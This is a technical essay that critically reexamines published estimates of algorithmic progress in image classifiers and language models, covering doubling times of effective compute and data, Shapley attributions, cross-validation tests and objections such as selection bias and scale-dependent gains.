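The reported growth rate of effective data, β_year/β_data, is 38 percent a year (−47 to 134), or a factor of about 1.46 a year and a doubling every 22 months. The coefficients in the table give 30 percent, but the difference is small compared with the interval, which runs from a yearly loss of more than a third of effective data to nearly a fourfold gain.

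An older and simpler estimate supports the pace of compute-augmenting progress. Thompson and colleagues added a single time trend to their regression of ImageNet performance on computation and found that three years of algorithmic improvement were equivalent to ten times the computing power, or a doubling every 11 months. The agreement is only approximate because they measured computation per pass through the network, not for the whole training run.

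Hernandez and Brown's figure of 16 months lies inside the new interval. Erdil and Besiroglu give two reasons why their own estimate is shorter, and neither is very convincing. The first is that AlexNet's accuracy is an easy target, but their estimate for a target of 60 percent, slightly below AlexNet's score, is 7.7 months, so the target cannot account for the gap. The second is that re-implementations of old networks benefit from newer software libraries, but faster libraries mostly let a processor do more operations per second. They do not reduce the number of operations, which is what both estimates are supposed to measure.

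### Dividing the credit with Shapley values

Because the equation is not linear, how much one change contributes to accuracy depends on which other changes came before it. The growth rate for each channel therefore does not show how much that channel contributed. Erdil and Besiroglu estimate the contributions with Shapley values, a method from game theory that averages a factor's contribution over every possible order of the changes.

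Take a hypothetical network built four years after AlexNet, with ten times the compute and the same images. The fitted equation predicts:

| Change from AlexNet | Accuracy (percent) |
|---|---|
| None | 60.7 |
| Ten times the compute | 66.4 |
| Four years of better algorithms | 71.1 |
| Both | 75.1 |

If the algorithms come first, they add 10.4 points and the compute then adds 4.0. If the compute comes first, it adds 5.7 points and the algorithms then add 8.7. Averaging the two orders gives about 9.5 points for algorithms and 4.9 for compute, so algorithms account for 66 percent of the gain.

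The same method separates the two kinds of algorithmic gain, with three factors and six possible orders. In this example, compute-augmenting progress gets 61 percent of the credit, data-augmenting progress 5 percent and the extra compute 34 percent.

These shares are very close to those that Erdil and Besiroglu report for the step from AlexNet to ResNet50. Here are some of their results, as percentages of the total improvement in accuracy:

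| Step | Compute-augmenting | Data-augmenting | More compute | More data |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AlexNet to ResNet50 | 59.7 | 5.2 | 35.1 | none |
| AlexNet to ResNeXt-101 | 64.7 | 5.9 | 29.3 | none |
| AlexNet to ViT-e | 36.0 | 5.6 | 43.6 | 14.8 |
| ResNet50 to ViT-e | 27.7 | 6.4 | 40.9 | 25.0 |
| ResNeXt-101 to ViT-e | 24.2 | 6.1 | 41.6 | 28.1 |

ViT-e is a much later network that learned from a larger collection of images. (For the first step, the published table puts the fall in error at 23.7 percentage points. Its other rows imply about 13.8, so this is probably a misprint.)

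Compute-augmenting progress accounts for 92 percent of the algorithmic improvement in the step to ResNet50 and 87 percent in the step to ViT-e. Across all eleven pairs in the study, it explains 4 to 11 times as much of the improvement as data-augmenting progress does. Erdil and Besiroglu attribute roughly 45 percent of the overall improvement to more compute, 45 percent to better algorithms and 10 percent to more data.

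The two channels differ much more here than in their growth rates of 101 and 38 percent, because their exponents differ. Doubling effective compute cuts the compute penalty by about 10 percent, while doubling effective data cuts the data penalty by only about 4 percent. So even fairly fast data-augmenting progress hardly changes the predicted accuracy.

Erdil and Besiroglu suggest that compute-augmenting innovations may have become less important over time, since their lead over data-augmenting ones is 11-fold for ResNet50 and only about 6-fold for ViT-e. This is weak evidence that the research itself changed. The model holds both yearly trends constant, so it cannot detect a shift from one kind of innovation to the other. The lead shrinks because the logistic curve flattens as compute grows, so further gains in effective compute are worth less. Erdil and Besiroglu considered a separate effect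 for each year, but they had too few networks, and most were recent. A trend over time may also be the wrong way to describe progress, since *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* argues that, for language models, the growth of compute may explain most of the measured progress.

### Is progress mostly compute-augmenting?

The finding on compute-augmenting progress is well supported. The estimate's interval excludes zero, and its central value is close to the one from Thompson and colleagues' simpler model. The finding that data-augmenting progress was slow rests on an estimate that the observations barely constrain. Its interval includes zero and overlaps the compute interval from 25 to 134 percent a year.

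Two quantities can differ even when the intervals around their estimates overlap. A rough check is to treat the two errors as independent and approximately normal. The growth rates then differ by 63 percentage points, with a standard error of about 67, so they could easily be equal. The difference between α_year and β_year looks more reliable, at 0.14 with a standard error of about 0.06. But Erdil and Besiroglu warn that the distributions are skewed and that the coefficients depend on one another, so neither calculation is a proper test.

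For the hypothetical network, compute-augmenting progress contributes 12 times as much accuracy as data-augmenting progress at the central estimates. The ratio would fall to about 3 if either β_year were at the top of its interval or α_year were at the bottom of its interval. Data-augmenting progress would contribute more only if both were at these extremes. "Mostly compute-augmenting" is therefore a reasonable best guess for the accuracy of networks like these. The claim is much weaker when applied to the multipliers themselves, and a laboratory short of data needs to know the data multiplier.

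Even the best guess depends on the form of the equation. AlexNet, ResNet50 and ResNeXt-101 all trained on the same number of images, so either channel could explain the rise in accuracy across them. The equation separates the channels by assuming that, as compute grows, a compute-augmenting gain helps less and a data-augmenting gain helps more. If the real curves have a different shape, the model could easily assign the gain to the wrong channel. Dataset size did not change in the step to ResNet50, so the 5.2 percent share for data-augmenting progress in that step is a prediction from the fitted curves. Estimating the effect of dataset size requires networks trained on other amounts of data, and in these comparisons those are the later ones. Dataset size therefore tends to rise with the year, which makes β_data and β_year hard to tell apart.

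A 2021 model that Erdil and Besiroglu mention also raises doubts about the fitted data ceiling. It reached around 87 percent with no additional training data. The fitted ceiling for that year is 87.6 percent, so by the equation the model should have needed tens of millions of times AlexNet's compute. Chance could explain this result, since the noise term amounts to more than a percentage point at that level. But the fitted ceiling could also be too low, or the ceiling could have risen faster than β_year implies.

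Erdil and Besiroglu also calculated the Shapley values on the log-odds of accuracy instead of accuracy itself. The compute-augmenting share for ViT-e fell from 36.0 to 33.7 percent and the data-augmenting share rose from 5.6 to 6.5 percent, so the choice of scale makes little difference. This comparison does not test the coefficients, because both calculations use the same fitted values.

### Later use of the estimate

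No later study appears to have separated compute-augmenting from data-augmenting progress in image classifiers again. Ho and colleagues applied a similar method to language models and got the opposite result. For vision, researchers have mostly reused the nine-month figure. *Estimating Idea Production* (2024) uses it as the doubling time of software efficiency in computer vision from 2012 to 2022, but calls such figures coarse approximations. It also says that neither measuring progress against a fixed target, as Hernandez and Brown did, nor fitting a model is completely satisfactory.

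The figure was still in use in October 2026. Tadepalli (2026), in *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion*, models whether AI systems that do AI research could make progress accelerate by itself. One input is the yearly growth of algorithmic efficiency, a weighted average of four estimates. The vision estimate is 0.92 a year (ln 2 divided by three quarters of a year) and has a weight of one sixth. Tadepalli treats it as the rate at which the compute needed for a fixed score falls, but it covers only compute-augmenting progress. Data-augmenting progress also reduces the compute needed when the set of images is fixed, so the total compute needed would fall somewhat faster, particularly near the data ceiling.

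More published networks would narrow the intervals, but an analyst working from published papers still could not control which algorithms or training data each network used. Ho and Whitfill (2025) point out this limitation in *The software intelligence explosion debate needs experiments*. They propose experiments that isolate the role of data by changing the algorithm while holding the training data fixed, or the reverse.

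## Fitting the model to language models

In March 2024 Ho and colleagues, including Erdil and Besiroglu, published a similar analysis of language models from 2012 to 2023. In its point estimates, almost all the measured progress acts like extra data, the reverse of the result for image classifiers. The group revised the analysis for NeurIPS, a machine-learning conference, later that year, and several figures changed noticeably. Both versions are now out of date, since neither covers a model newer than 2023.

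### The models and their scores

Ho and colleagues collected about 410 models with published perplexities from 226 papers. Perplexity is e raised to the power of the loss. A loss of 3 gives a perplexity of about 20, which means the network is on average as uncertain as if it were choosing among 20 equally likely tokens. The scores come from three standard tests. Penn Treebank is an old collection of mostly newspaper text. WikiText-2 and WikiText-103 use the same Wikipedia articles for testing but have different vocabularies and amounts of training text.

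The equation needs each model's perplexity per token, publication date, parameter count and dataset size, which were all available for only about 231 models. The main fit uses at most three models per paper, because variants of one network from the same paper provide much less evidence than the same number of models from different papers. This limit removed about 50 models, which would leave around 180. Training data here means distinct tokens, as it meant distinct images in the vision study.

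Published perplexities are only roughly comparable. Switching from whole words to pieces of words can cut perplexity by about 30 percent in an otherwise unchanged network, while a year of measured progress cuts it by about 10 percent. Networks that read longer passages at once also predict better. By a rough calculation, the yearly drop in loss from reading longer passages was 10 to 60 percent as large as the drop from algorithmic progress.

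Some models had trained on a benchmark's test text. In the conference version, Ho and colleagues classed about 85 percent of the models as trained on a benchmark's training text but not its test text, and about 2 percent as trained on neither, which leaves roughly 13 percent trained on both. Refitting the equation to the 85 percent changed the doubling time of effective compute only from 6.1 to 5.7 months, so this contamination does not explain the result.

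### The preferred equation

After comparing about 90 specifications, Ho and colleagues chose this one:

L = exp[α_const − α_year × t − α_param × ln(N/N₀)] + exp[β_const − β_year × t − β_data × ln(D/D₀)]

Here t is the number of years since a reference date, and N₀ and D₀ are the minimum values of N and D in the dataset. This is the augmented Chinchilla law in different notation, with E set to zero. The exponents are α_param and β_data. Each year of progress shrinks the parameter term by a proportion α_year and the data term by a proportion β_year. The two constants differ between benchmarks, while the other four coefficients are shared.

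The fitted exponents in the preprint are much smaller than those in the corrected Chinchilla law. α_param is 0.068, compared with 0.348, and β_data is 0.040, compared with 0.366. Ho and colleagues suggest that the range of compute their models used explains the difference. About 80 percent of the models with known compute used between 4 × 10¹⁷ and 10²² operations, and in much of that range the Chinchilla law has a similar slope to an older scaling law with a much smaller exponent.

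Leaving out E probably also matters. Without it, the two terms have to account for the whole loss, most of which scaling cannot remove, and this naturally leads to small exponents. When Ho and colleagues added E to the equation, the exponents hardly changed. But the fitted value of E for WikiText-103 was zero to three decimal places, so the test does not show how a realistic value would affect the exponents. The doubling times are more reliable than the exponents because they depend only on the ratio between the yearly trends and the exponents, and leaving out E shrinks both by similar proportions.

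### Doubling times by hand

These are the main coefficients in the two versions:

| Coefficient | Preprint (95 percent interval) | Conference version (90 percent interval) |
|---|---|---|
| α_year | 0.004 (−0.058 to 0.032) | −0.001 (−0.032 to 0.017) |
| α_param | 0.068 (0.045 to 0.127) | 0.083 (0.058 to 0.102) |
| β_year | 0.036 (−0.002 to 0.080) | 0.038 (0.017 to 0.082) |
| β_data | 0.040 (0.023 to 0.062) | 0.030 (0.020 to 0.050) |

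Dividing an exponent by its yearly trend and multiplying by ln 2 gives a doubling time. For the preprint:

effective parameters: 0.068/0.004 × 0.693 = 11.8 years

effective data: 0.040/0.036 × 0.693 = 0.77 years, or about 9 months

Effective compute is the product of the two, so their doublings per year add up:

1/11.8 + 1/0.77 = 1.38 doublings a year, or one every 8.7 months

Ho and colleagues report a median doubling time for effective compute of 8.4 months over 100 bootstrap refits, with a 95 percent interval of 4.5 to 14.3 months. Effective compute therefore grows by a factor of about 2.7 per year, with a range from 1.8 to 6.3. Effective data accounts for 94 percent of the growth rate calculated by hand.

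The conference version's estimates go further in the same direction, with effective data doubling every 6.6 months and effective parameters shrinking by about 1 percent a year. It reports a median doubling time of 6.1 months for effective compute, with a 90 percent interval of 3.3 to 11.3 months.

Ho and colleagues explain that they reviewed the dataset a second time and corrected errors. They also changed how they pool results across equations. The conference abstract gives a halving time of about 8 months, with an interval of 2 to 22. This interval is wider than the preprint's 5 to 14 partly because it covers all the pooled equations, while the preprint's covers only the preferred one. The preferred equation's own 95 percent interval widened from 4.5–14.3 months to 2.4–14.8.

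The estimated saving from Chinchilla's rule changed more, falling from a factor of 1.75–4 in the preprint to 1.25–1.6 in the conference version. The web summary by Ho and colleagues still equates the rule with 8 to 16 months of algorithmic progress, but at the revised doubling times, the revised factors amount to about 2 to 5 months.

### How much of the improvement came from algorithms

Ho and colleagues also calculated Shapley values, as in the vision study. These are some of the preprint's results, as percentages of the total improvement:

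| Step | More parameters | More data | Parameter efficiency | Data efficiency |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| RNN (2012) to LSTM (2016) | 12.7 | 46.5 | 4.9 | 35.9 |
| RNN (2012) to GPT-3 (2021) | 48.6 | 32.4 | 2.1 | 16.8 |
| LSTM (2016) to Transformer (2018) | 79.3 | 0.0 | 2.7 | 18.1 |
| Transformer (2018) to GPT-2 (2019) | 48.7 | 46.3 | 0.6 | 4.3 |
| Transformer (2018) to Gopher (2021) | 56.1 | 31.1 | 1.5 | 11.3 |

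Recurrent neural networks (RNNs), which include the LSTM, read text one token at a time. From the RNN of 2012 to GPT-3, scaling accounts for 81 percent of the improvement and algorithms for 19 percent. Across all twelve pairs of models in the preprint, algorithms account for about 5 to 41 percent of the improvement.

Data efficiency receives 87 to 89 percent of the credit for algorithms in every pair. The same four coefficients produce all twelve rows, so their agreement is not independent evidence. This share is slightly lower than data efficiency's 94 percent share of the growth rate because the exponents differ. Doubling effective parameters cuts the parameter term by 4.6 percent, while doubling effective data cuts the data term by only 2.7 percent.

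The evidence for data efficiency is indirect in the step from the LSTM to the Transformer. Data efficiency is credited with 18.1 percent of the improvement, although the amount of training data did not change. As with ResNet50, this share comes from the fitted curves, since nobody trained the Transformer on less text. The conference version credits data efficiency with 24.4 percent of the improvement from the RNN to GPT-3. It omits the column for parameter efficiency because the values are almost always zero.

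### Why the total is firmer than its parts

According to Ho and colleagues, neither yearly trend differs significantly from zero at the 5 percent level, but the growth of effective compute does, because errors in the two trends tend to cancel. Bootstrap refits with a high α_year usually have a low β_year, and vice versa.

Suppose both terms of the equation equal 1.5 for some network, which gives a loss of 3. With the preprint's trends, a year of progress lowers the loss by about

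1.5 × 0.004 + 1.5 × 0.036 = 0.06

If the trends were swapped, so that α_year was 0.036 and β_year was 0.004, the loss would again fall by 0.06. The scores of such networks therefore determine the sum of the trends much better than the size of each. Networks with very different ratios of parameters to data could separate the two trends, but the small exponents make even those networks less informative. These exponents imply an elasticity of substitution of about 0.95, close to the Cobb-Douglas value of 1.

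In 1,000 bootstrap refits, the sum α_year + β_year was positive 95.2 percent of the time (94.9 percent in the conference version). The standard errors of the two trends are 0.021 and 0.023. If the errors were independent and normal, the sum would be positive only about 90 percent of the time. A correlation of about −0.4 between them would raise this to 95 percent. This calculation is rough, and the real distributions are skewed.

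A positive sum in 95.2 percent of refits is weaker evidence than it may sound, since a two-sided test at the 5 percent level would require 97.5 percent. But the sum is not quite the quantity of interest. The growth of effective compute is

α_year/α_param + β_year/β_data

which gives β_year more weight because β_data is the smaller exponent. A refit with α_year = −0.050 and β_year = 0.045 has a negative sum, yet at the preprint's exponents its effective compute still grows by nearly 50 percent a year. The better evidence for the total is therefore the interval for the doubling time itself.

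Because of the same weighting, the total depends on the split. Swapping the two trends in the preprint would lengthen the doubling time of effective compute from 8.7 to 13.2 months but would barely change how well the equation fits the example network. Both values lie within the reported interval.

Small changes to the equation show the same pattern. Ho and colleagues refitted it in several ways to check the doubling time, and the preprint's tables of coefficients imply these yearly growth factors:

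| Fit | Effective parameters | Effective data | Effective compute |
|---|---|---|---|
| Preferred equation | 1.06 | 2.46 | 2.6 |
| With an irreducible loss | 1.12 | 2.23 | 2.5 |
| Allowing for similar models within a paper | 1.41 | 1.68 | 2.4 |
| With a separate term for transformers | 0.64 | 6.7 | 4.3 |

The third fit keeps all the models from each paper and estimates how strongly their errors correlate. This brings the split between compute-augmenting and data-augmenting progress much closer to even but barely changes the total. The last fit lowers both terms by the same proportion for transformers, so it assumes that the transformer's gain is Hicks-neutral. The yearly trends estimated for the remaining progress are hard to believe, because they imply that methods make parameters a third less effective every year and data nearly seven times more effective.

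That fit also estimates that the transformer's contribution was equivalent to having about 7 times the compute (3.3 to 45.7) in the preprint and 9.6 times (4.3 to 34.5) in the conference version.

### The contrast with image classifiers

Much of the apparent reversal between vision and language arises because the vision equation uses compute in place of parameters. With both sets of estimates converted to the same inputs, the preprint's language models gained a factor of 2.6 a year in compute (ab) and 2.5 in data (b), while the image classifiers gained 2.7 in compute and 1.46 in data. The compute factors are almost identical, and the vision interval for data, about 0.6 to 3.8, easily includes 2.5. The two studies therefore don't show that progress took a different direction in the two fields. Their central estimates differ mainly in how much data efficiency improved, which both studies measured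 poorly.

### Objections to the total

Later critics have questioned the estimated growth of effective compute as well as its split. Whitfill (2025), in *Note on Selection Bias in Observational Estimates of Algorithmic Progress*, points out that under the equation, every laboratory has the same algorithms in a given year. But some laboratories have better methods than others, which may affect how much data they choose to use.

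If laboratories with better methods also use more data, the fit attributes part of the effect of their skill to the data, making the estimate of β_data too high and the estimate of progress too low. If better methods let a laboratory use less data, the errors are reversed. Whitfill simulated both cases with the actual dataset sizes and dates, and with true progress of 45 percent a year. A correlation of 0.5 between data and unobserved skill reduced the estimate of progress to 16.5 percent, and a correlation of −0.5 raised it to 93 percent. The size of the bias depends on how much laboratories differ, which is unknown.

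Whitfill also notes that the estimated data exponent is about 0.37 in experiments with fixed algorithms but about 0.04 in the fit to published models. Taken at face value, the gap means progress is overstated about ninefold, although Whitfill calls this very much a first-pass argument.

The gap is probably less than ninefold, because the experimental exponent applies to the loss minus E, while the other applies to the total loss. For a network with 900 million parameters and 18 billion tokens, the corrected Chinchilla law implies that one percent more data lowers the total loss by 0.053 percent. The preprint's fit implies about 0.02 percent, since the data term makes up nearly half the loss. This comparison is loose because the test texts differ, but it suggests a gap closer to threefold.

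A cruder method also suggests slower progress, though not nine times slower. Ho and colleagues looked for later networks that matched the perplexity of two earlier ones, Megatron-LM and ALiBi, and compared how much compute they used. The compute needed halved every 11.7 months for Megatron-LM's perplexity and every 16.6 months for ALiBi's, whereas a halving time nine times longer than 6.1 months would be more than four years. These comparisons involve only a handful of networks, and the laboratories' choices could also bias them.

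The other objection concerns the size of the gain that Ho and colleagues estimate. They extrapolate from their doubling time to get a 22,000-fold gain between 2014 and 2023, but warn that they never observed a gain of even 10,000-fold in their data. The figure is also very sensitive to the doubling time. Over those nine years, a doubling time of 8.4 months gives a gain of roughly 7,000-fold, and one of 6.1 months gives roughly 200,000-fold.

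*On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* reports an attempt to account for the 22,000-fold gain by experiment. Removing known improvements from small transformers showed that they contributed less than a factor of 10, and published estimates for other improvements added less than another factor of 10. The gains also overlapped. Multiplying the separate effects predicted a 21.7-fold gain over an LSTM, but the improvements combined gave a 7.9-fold gain.

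The transformer's advantage over the LSTM grew with scale, from 7.9-fold at an easy loss target to 29-fold at a harder one. Extrapolated from networks of at most 29 million parameters to the compute of 2023, the identified improvements total 3,360-fold. That is a long extrapolation, but it is still good evidence that the average doubling time does not describe the gains in small training runs.

### What a reader can quote

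The safest figure is the total from the conference version, where Ho and colleagues estimate that the compute needed to reach a given perplexity halved about every 8 months from 2012 to 2023, with a 90 percent interval of roughly 2 to 22 months. Anyone who quotes the preferred equation's 6.1 months should give its own interval, 3.3 to 11.3 months. Both figures cover only pretraining, the initial training on large amounts of text, and count better training text as algorithmic progress. The objections about selection and scale are reasons to treat both figures as estimates for the largest training runs, and possibly as overestimates of the pace of progress even there.

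The separate doubling times of 12 years and 9 months do not deserve the same confidence. A reader can say that the point estimates make progress in language models almost wholly data-augmenting, provided the same sentence adds that the data barely constrain the split. The conference version supports a slightly stronger statement, that data efficiency probably improved, because its 90 percent interval for β_year lies above zero. (Its text still says that neither trend is significant at 5 percent, which is a stricter standard.)

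A laboratory that has run out of text would need to know how fast effective data alone grows. With β_data held at the preprint's 0.040, the ends of the interval for β_year correspond to a 5 percent yearly loss of effective data and a sevenfold yearly gain.

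## Checking whether the data can tell the two channels apart

Fitting the augmented law to published networks produces a growth rate for each channel, even if the data contain too little information to separate them. A simple test is to move the gain to a different place in the equation and see whether the predictions get worse.

### Comparing rival equations

Ho and colleagues ran this test by leave-one-out cross-validation. They fitted an equation to all the language models but one, predicted the loss of the omitted model, and repeated this until they had omitted each model once. An equation's score is the mean squared error of these predictions. They tried 15 equations, each with six strengths of a penalty on large coefficients, which makes up the 90 or so specifications they compared. These are the best scores for equations that differ in where progress enters:

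| Where progress enters | Preprint | Conference version |
|---|---|---|
| Parameters and data, separately | 0.0486 | 0.0468 |
| Data only | 0.0487 | 0.0467 |
| Parameters only | 0.0493 | 0.0461 |
| Both, through one neutral factor | 0.0490 | 0.0457 |
| Nowhere | 0.0631 | 0.0629 |

Taking square roots gives the size of a typical miss, which is about 0.22 for the first four equations, which include algorithmic progress, and 0.25 for the last, which doesn't. So the models show that algorithms improved, but not which input the improvement multiplied. In the preprint, the worst of the four equations with progress has a squared error only 1.4 percent above the best. Changing only the strength of the penalty raises the preferred equation's squared error from 0.0486 to 0.0505, nearly three times that gap.

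The ranking also changed when the dataset was corrected. The equation with separate channels was the best of the four in the preprint and is the worst in the conference version, and "parameters only" has overtaken "data only". Whether the benchmarks share constants can also reverse the order, though that choice has nothing to do with the direction of progress. All the equations in the table give each of the three benchmarks its own constants. When the benchmarks share constants, "parameters only" beats "data only" in both versions, with 0.0522 against 0.0537 in the preprint and 0.0473 against 0.0505 in the conference version.

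After the corrections, even an equation with neither channel of progress predicts fairly well. The compute-only equation had an error of 0.72 in the preprint, which was a good reason to reject it. Ho and colleagues repeat in the conference version that it predicts far worse than its rivals, but its error there is only 0.055, lower than that of the equation with neither channel. The main reason to reject it now is its odd implications, such as the network with one parameter.

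It is hard to tell the two channels apart by cross-validation because the rival equations make nearly the same predictions for most networks. Swapping the two yearly trends changes a prediction only when the equation's two terms are unequal. For example, with a parameter term of 2 and a data term of 1, the loss falls by 0.044 a year under the preprint's trends and by 0.076 under the swapped ones.

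Such a network would be very unusual. With the preprint's exponents, moving the two penalties from equal to a ratio of 2 to 1 takes about 70 times fewer parameters and 25,000 times more data. That multiplies the tokens per parameter by 1.7 million, while the collected models span only a little over five orders of magnitude. With the corrected Chinchilla exponents, the same change would take only a sevenfold increase in tokens per parameter. The difficulty therefore comes partly from the networks and partly from the preprint's small fitted exponents.

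### Changing the definition of data

In their main fit, Ho and colleagues use dataset size, which counts only distinct tokens. They also test tokens seen, which counts every repeat in full, and a version with diminishing returns, which gives repeats less weight because earlier work had found that their benefit drops significantly after about four epochs.

The preprint's coefficients for the three definitions imply very different yearly growth factors:

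| Definition of D | α_year | β_year | Effective parameters | Effective data | Effective compute |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dataset size | 0.004 | 0.036 | 1.06 | 2.5 | 2.6 |
| Tokens seen, diminishing returns | −0.012 | 0.062 | 0.86 | 5.6 | 4.8 |
| Tokens seen | −0.069 | 0.075 | 0.60 | 23 | 14 |

Taken literally, the last row means that every year parameters lose 40 percent of their effectiveness while data becomes 23 times as effective. That is not credible, and the 95 percent intervals for both trends in that row include zero, but the evidence from these networks does not rule it out. The rows differ only in how the networks' data was counted and, as a result, in which networks the fit could use.

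Correcting the dataset had an effect of similar size. The fit that accounts for similarity between models from the same paper gave the preprint's most even split, with yearly factors of 1.41 for parameters and 1.68 for data. In the conference version, the same fit's coefficients imply factors of about 0.65 for parameters and 20 for data.

The doubling time of effective compute is steadier, though less so than the preprint suggested. Many papers do not state the number of epochs, so Ho and colleagues either dropped those models (about 90) or assumed a single epoch.

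| Definition of D | Unknown epochs | Preprint, months (95 percent interval) | Conference version, months |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dataset size | not needed | 8.4 (4.5 to 14.3) | 6.1 |
| Tokens seen | dropped | 3.5 (1.4 to 20.9) | 3.0 |
| Tokens seen | assumed to be 1 | 9.1 (4.8 to 16.9) | 1.7 |
| Diminishing returns | dropped | 5.7 (1.7 to 28.0) | 3.4 |
| Diminishing returns | assumed to be 1 | 9.2 (4.8 to 18.1) | 5.8 |

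In the preprint, the two fits that assume a single epoch agree well with the main estimate, partly because a network with an assumed epoch count of 1 has the same D under every definition. The fits that exclude those networks are a more independent test, and they give shorter doubling times with much wider intervals.

In the conference version, the fit that defines data as tokens seen and assumes a single epoch clearly fails. Its interval for the doubling time runs from −7.3 to 20.2 months, and a negative doubling time means that effective compute shrank. Ho and colleagues conclude that this fit shows no significant improvement, and they suspect that the single-epoch assumption is the problem. They are also sceptical of defining data as tokens seen, since some papers report 100 to 1,000 epochs and networks learn little from late repeats. The most sensible remaining alternative to dataset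 size is a definition with diminishing returns to repeated data, but it also turns the trend for parameters negative.

The split probably moves because of the earliest models. Many of them trained only on a benchmark's own small training text. If they went over it many times, counting the repeats makes their datasets look much larger, so data appears to have grown less between the early and late models. Growth in data then explains less of the fall in loss, and the yearly trend on the data term has to explain more.

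The definition of D also changes what b means. If D counts distinct tokens, extra passes over the same text raise b, so part of the measured gain in data efficiency may come from extra compute.

### Gains that grow with scale

The two multipliers are assumed to have the same value for small and large networks. *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* tests this assumption by comparing three training recipes: an LSTM, a "Retro" transformer built from early components, and a modern transformer. All three used the same web text and tokenizer, with 40 tokens per parameter. The transformers had 1.6 to 29 million parameters and the LSTMs 1.6 to 20.5 million, and the researchers tuned the learning rate separately for each type.

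They then subtracted an irreducible loss of 1.9 and fitted the best remaining loss at each level of compute:

LSTM: 39.7 × C^(−0.067)

Retro transformer: 74.9 × C^(−0.089)

Modern transformer: 86.2 × C^(−0.093)

Setting the first and last expressions equal relates the amounts of compute the LSTM and the modern transformer need to reach the same loss. The modern transformer's advantage grows in proportion to C^(1 − 0.067/0.093), or C^0.28, where C is the LSTM's compute. Each tenfold increase in C therefore nearly doubles the advantage. The two transformers have similar exponents, so the improvements from one to the other act much more like a constant multiplier.

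Extrapolated to the compute of 2023, about 1.3 × 10²² operations, the switch from the LSTM to a transformer contributes a factor of 352 to a total gain of 3,360. The rebalancing to Chinchilla's split contributes a factor of 3.7, and everything that does not depend on scale contributes a factor of 2.6. At 10¹⁶ operations, the total gain could be only about 20. The 2023 total is very sensitive to the gap between the LSTM's and the transformer's exponents. If that gap were 25 percent smaller or larger, with the measured loss at 10¹⁶ operations unchanged, the total would be 485 or 35,860, respectively. The two changes that depend on scale still account for most of the gain across that range.

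A gain of this kind can look like steady algorithmic progress even when no new algorithms are being invented. The same study considers a series of ever larger transformers that all use a mixture of experts, a design in which only part of the network processes each token. Their efficiency relative to LSTMs grows by about 63 percent a year, but their advantage over ordinary transformers stays at a constant factor of 2. Some of the yearly progress estimated from fits to published models may therefore be growth in compute.

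The experiment also does not show which channel the transformer improved. Under the Chinchilla law, the compute exponent is αβ/(α + β). If an LSTM had α = β = 0.134, its compute exponent would be 0.067. Raising α alone to 0.304, β alone to 0.304, or both to 0.186 would increase it to 0.093. These cases are equivalent for a laboratory with plenty of text. For a laboratory short of text, raising β reduces the data penalty, while raising α does not change it. The published fits relate loss only to compute, so they are consistent with any of these cases.

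Cross-validation in the conference version gives some independent support for gains that depend on scale. Letting transformers have their own exponents lowers the error of an equation with yearly progress from 0.0468 to 0.0438, a bigger improvement than any choice of channel achieves. In an equation without yearly progress, it lowers the error from 0.0629 to 0.0567, a drop nearly two fifths as large as the one from adding both yearly trends. The preprint's data showed no such benefit, so the result depends on the corrections.

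Ho and colleagues also estimated progress among the 127 models that are not transformers. The central estimate of the doubling time was 8.8 months, close to the main result, but its interval ran from −30.6 to 34.8 months. Excluding transformers removed about half the data, and the rest was not enough to establish whether there had been any progress.

### Why rebalancing belongs to neither channel

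Rebalancing changes N and D but leaves a and b alone, as in the comparison of Gopher with Chinchilla. *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* estimates its benefit by holding the scaling law fixed and changing only how trainers divide their compute. Under the older rule, published in 2020, the division was

N = 3.6 × 10⁻⁶ × C^0.73 and D = 4.6 × 10⁴ × C^0.27

For 1.3 × 10²² operations, this gives a network of 50 billion parameters trained on 43 billion tokens. With the corrected Chinchilla coefficients, the best choice is about 10 billion parameters and 210 billion tokens, which lowers the predicted loss from 2.18 to 2.13.

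The factor of 3.7 comes from Hoffmann and colleagues' original coefficients. With the corrected ones, the same calculation gives about 2.4.

In an equation that contains N and D, the benefit of rebalancing should appear as an effect of those inputs, not in the yearly trends. This affects the comparison with the 22,000-fold gain, which Ho and colleagues extrapolated from yearly trends. *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* includes rebalancing in its total gain of 3,360-fold, which it reports as 6.5-fold short of the 22,000-fold gain. Without rebalancing, the total is about 910-fold and the gap is about 24-fold.

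Some of the benefit probably ends up in the trends, because the fitted exponents are poor guides to the best split. With the preprint's exponents, and assuming that the two terms are equal and add up to 2.2, moving from the first network to the second raises the predicted loss by about 0.06. The corrected Chinchilla law predicts a fall of 0.05. If laboratories rebalanced and their models improved, the difference of 0.11 would appear in the fit as noise or as progress, and it equals about two and a half years of progress at the preprint's rate. Ho and colleagues warn that their coefficients are not reliable enough to decide how to scale a model.

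### Laboratories that choose their own inputs

The selection bias that Whitfill describes would remain even if the form of the equation were right, and it can affect the estimated split between the two channels as well as the estimate of total progress. If more skilled laboratories chose larger datasets but not larger networks, the estimate of β_data would be too high, but the estimate of α_param might not be. Only data-augmenting progress would then look slower than it was.

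Cross-validation does not protect against this bias. The omitted model comes from the same population of laboratories, which made their choices in the same way, so a biased coefficient can still predict it well. An experimenter who assigned the inputs without regard to recipe quality would remove the connection between the two.

Epoch AI's essay on software progress warns about statistical assumptions but holds that almost all the evidence points to very fast progress, with the compute needed for a given capability falling several-fold a year. *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)*, an essay revised in February 2026, lists three similar figures for how long that compute takes to halve: 8 months from Ho and colleagues, the equivalent of 6 months from a guess by Anthropic's chief executive Dario Amodei, and the equivalent of 7½ months from an estimate based on prices. But the guess and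 the price estimate are figures for total efficiency, so their agreement with Ho and colleagues' figure is no evidence about how progress divides between the two channels.

### Why vision and language gave opposite answers

These weaknesses make it less surprising that the vision and language studies disagree. Much of the disagreement arises because they use different inputs, but some remains when both sets of estimates are expressed in terms of parameters and data. If the number of epochs is unchanged, the vision estimates correspond to yearly factors of about 1.9 for parameters and 1.5 for data. The preprint's factors for language are 1.06 and 2.5.

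The two studies also discourage large coefficients in different ways. The vision study's prior penalises the square of each slope, so it favours splitting a given total evenly between the yearly trends. The language study uses an L1 penalty, which is proportional to absolute size. If it covers the yearly trends, the penalty is the same however a given total is divided, unless one of the trends is negative. Neither penalty favours the lopsided result that its study reported, so the penalties are unlikely to be the main reason for the disagreement. They could still contribute indirectly by changing the exponents, especially in vision, where the networks provide little evidence about the effect of more data.

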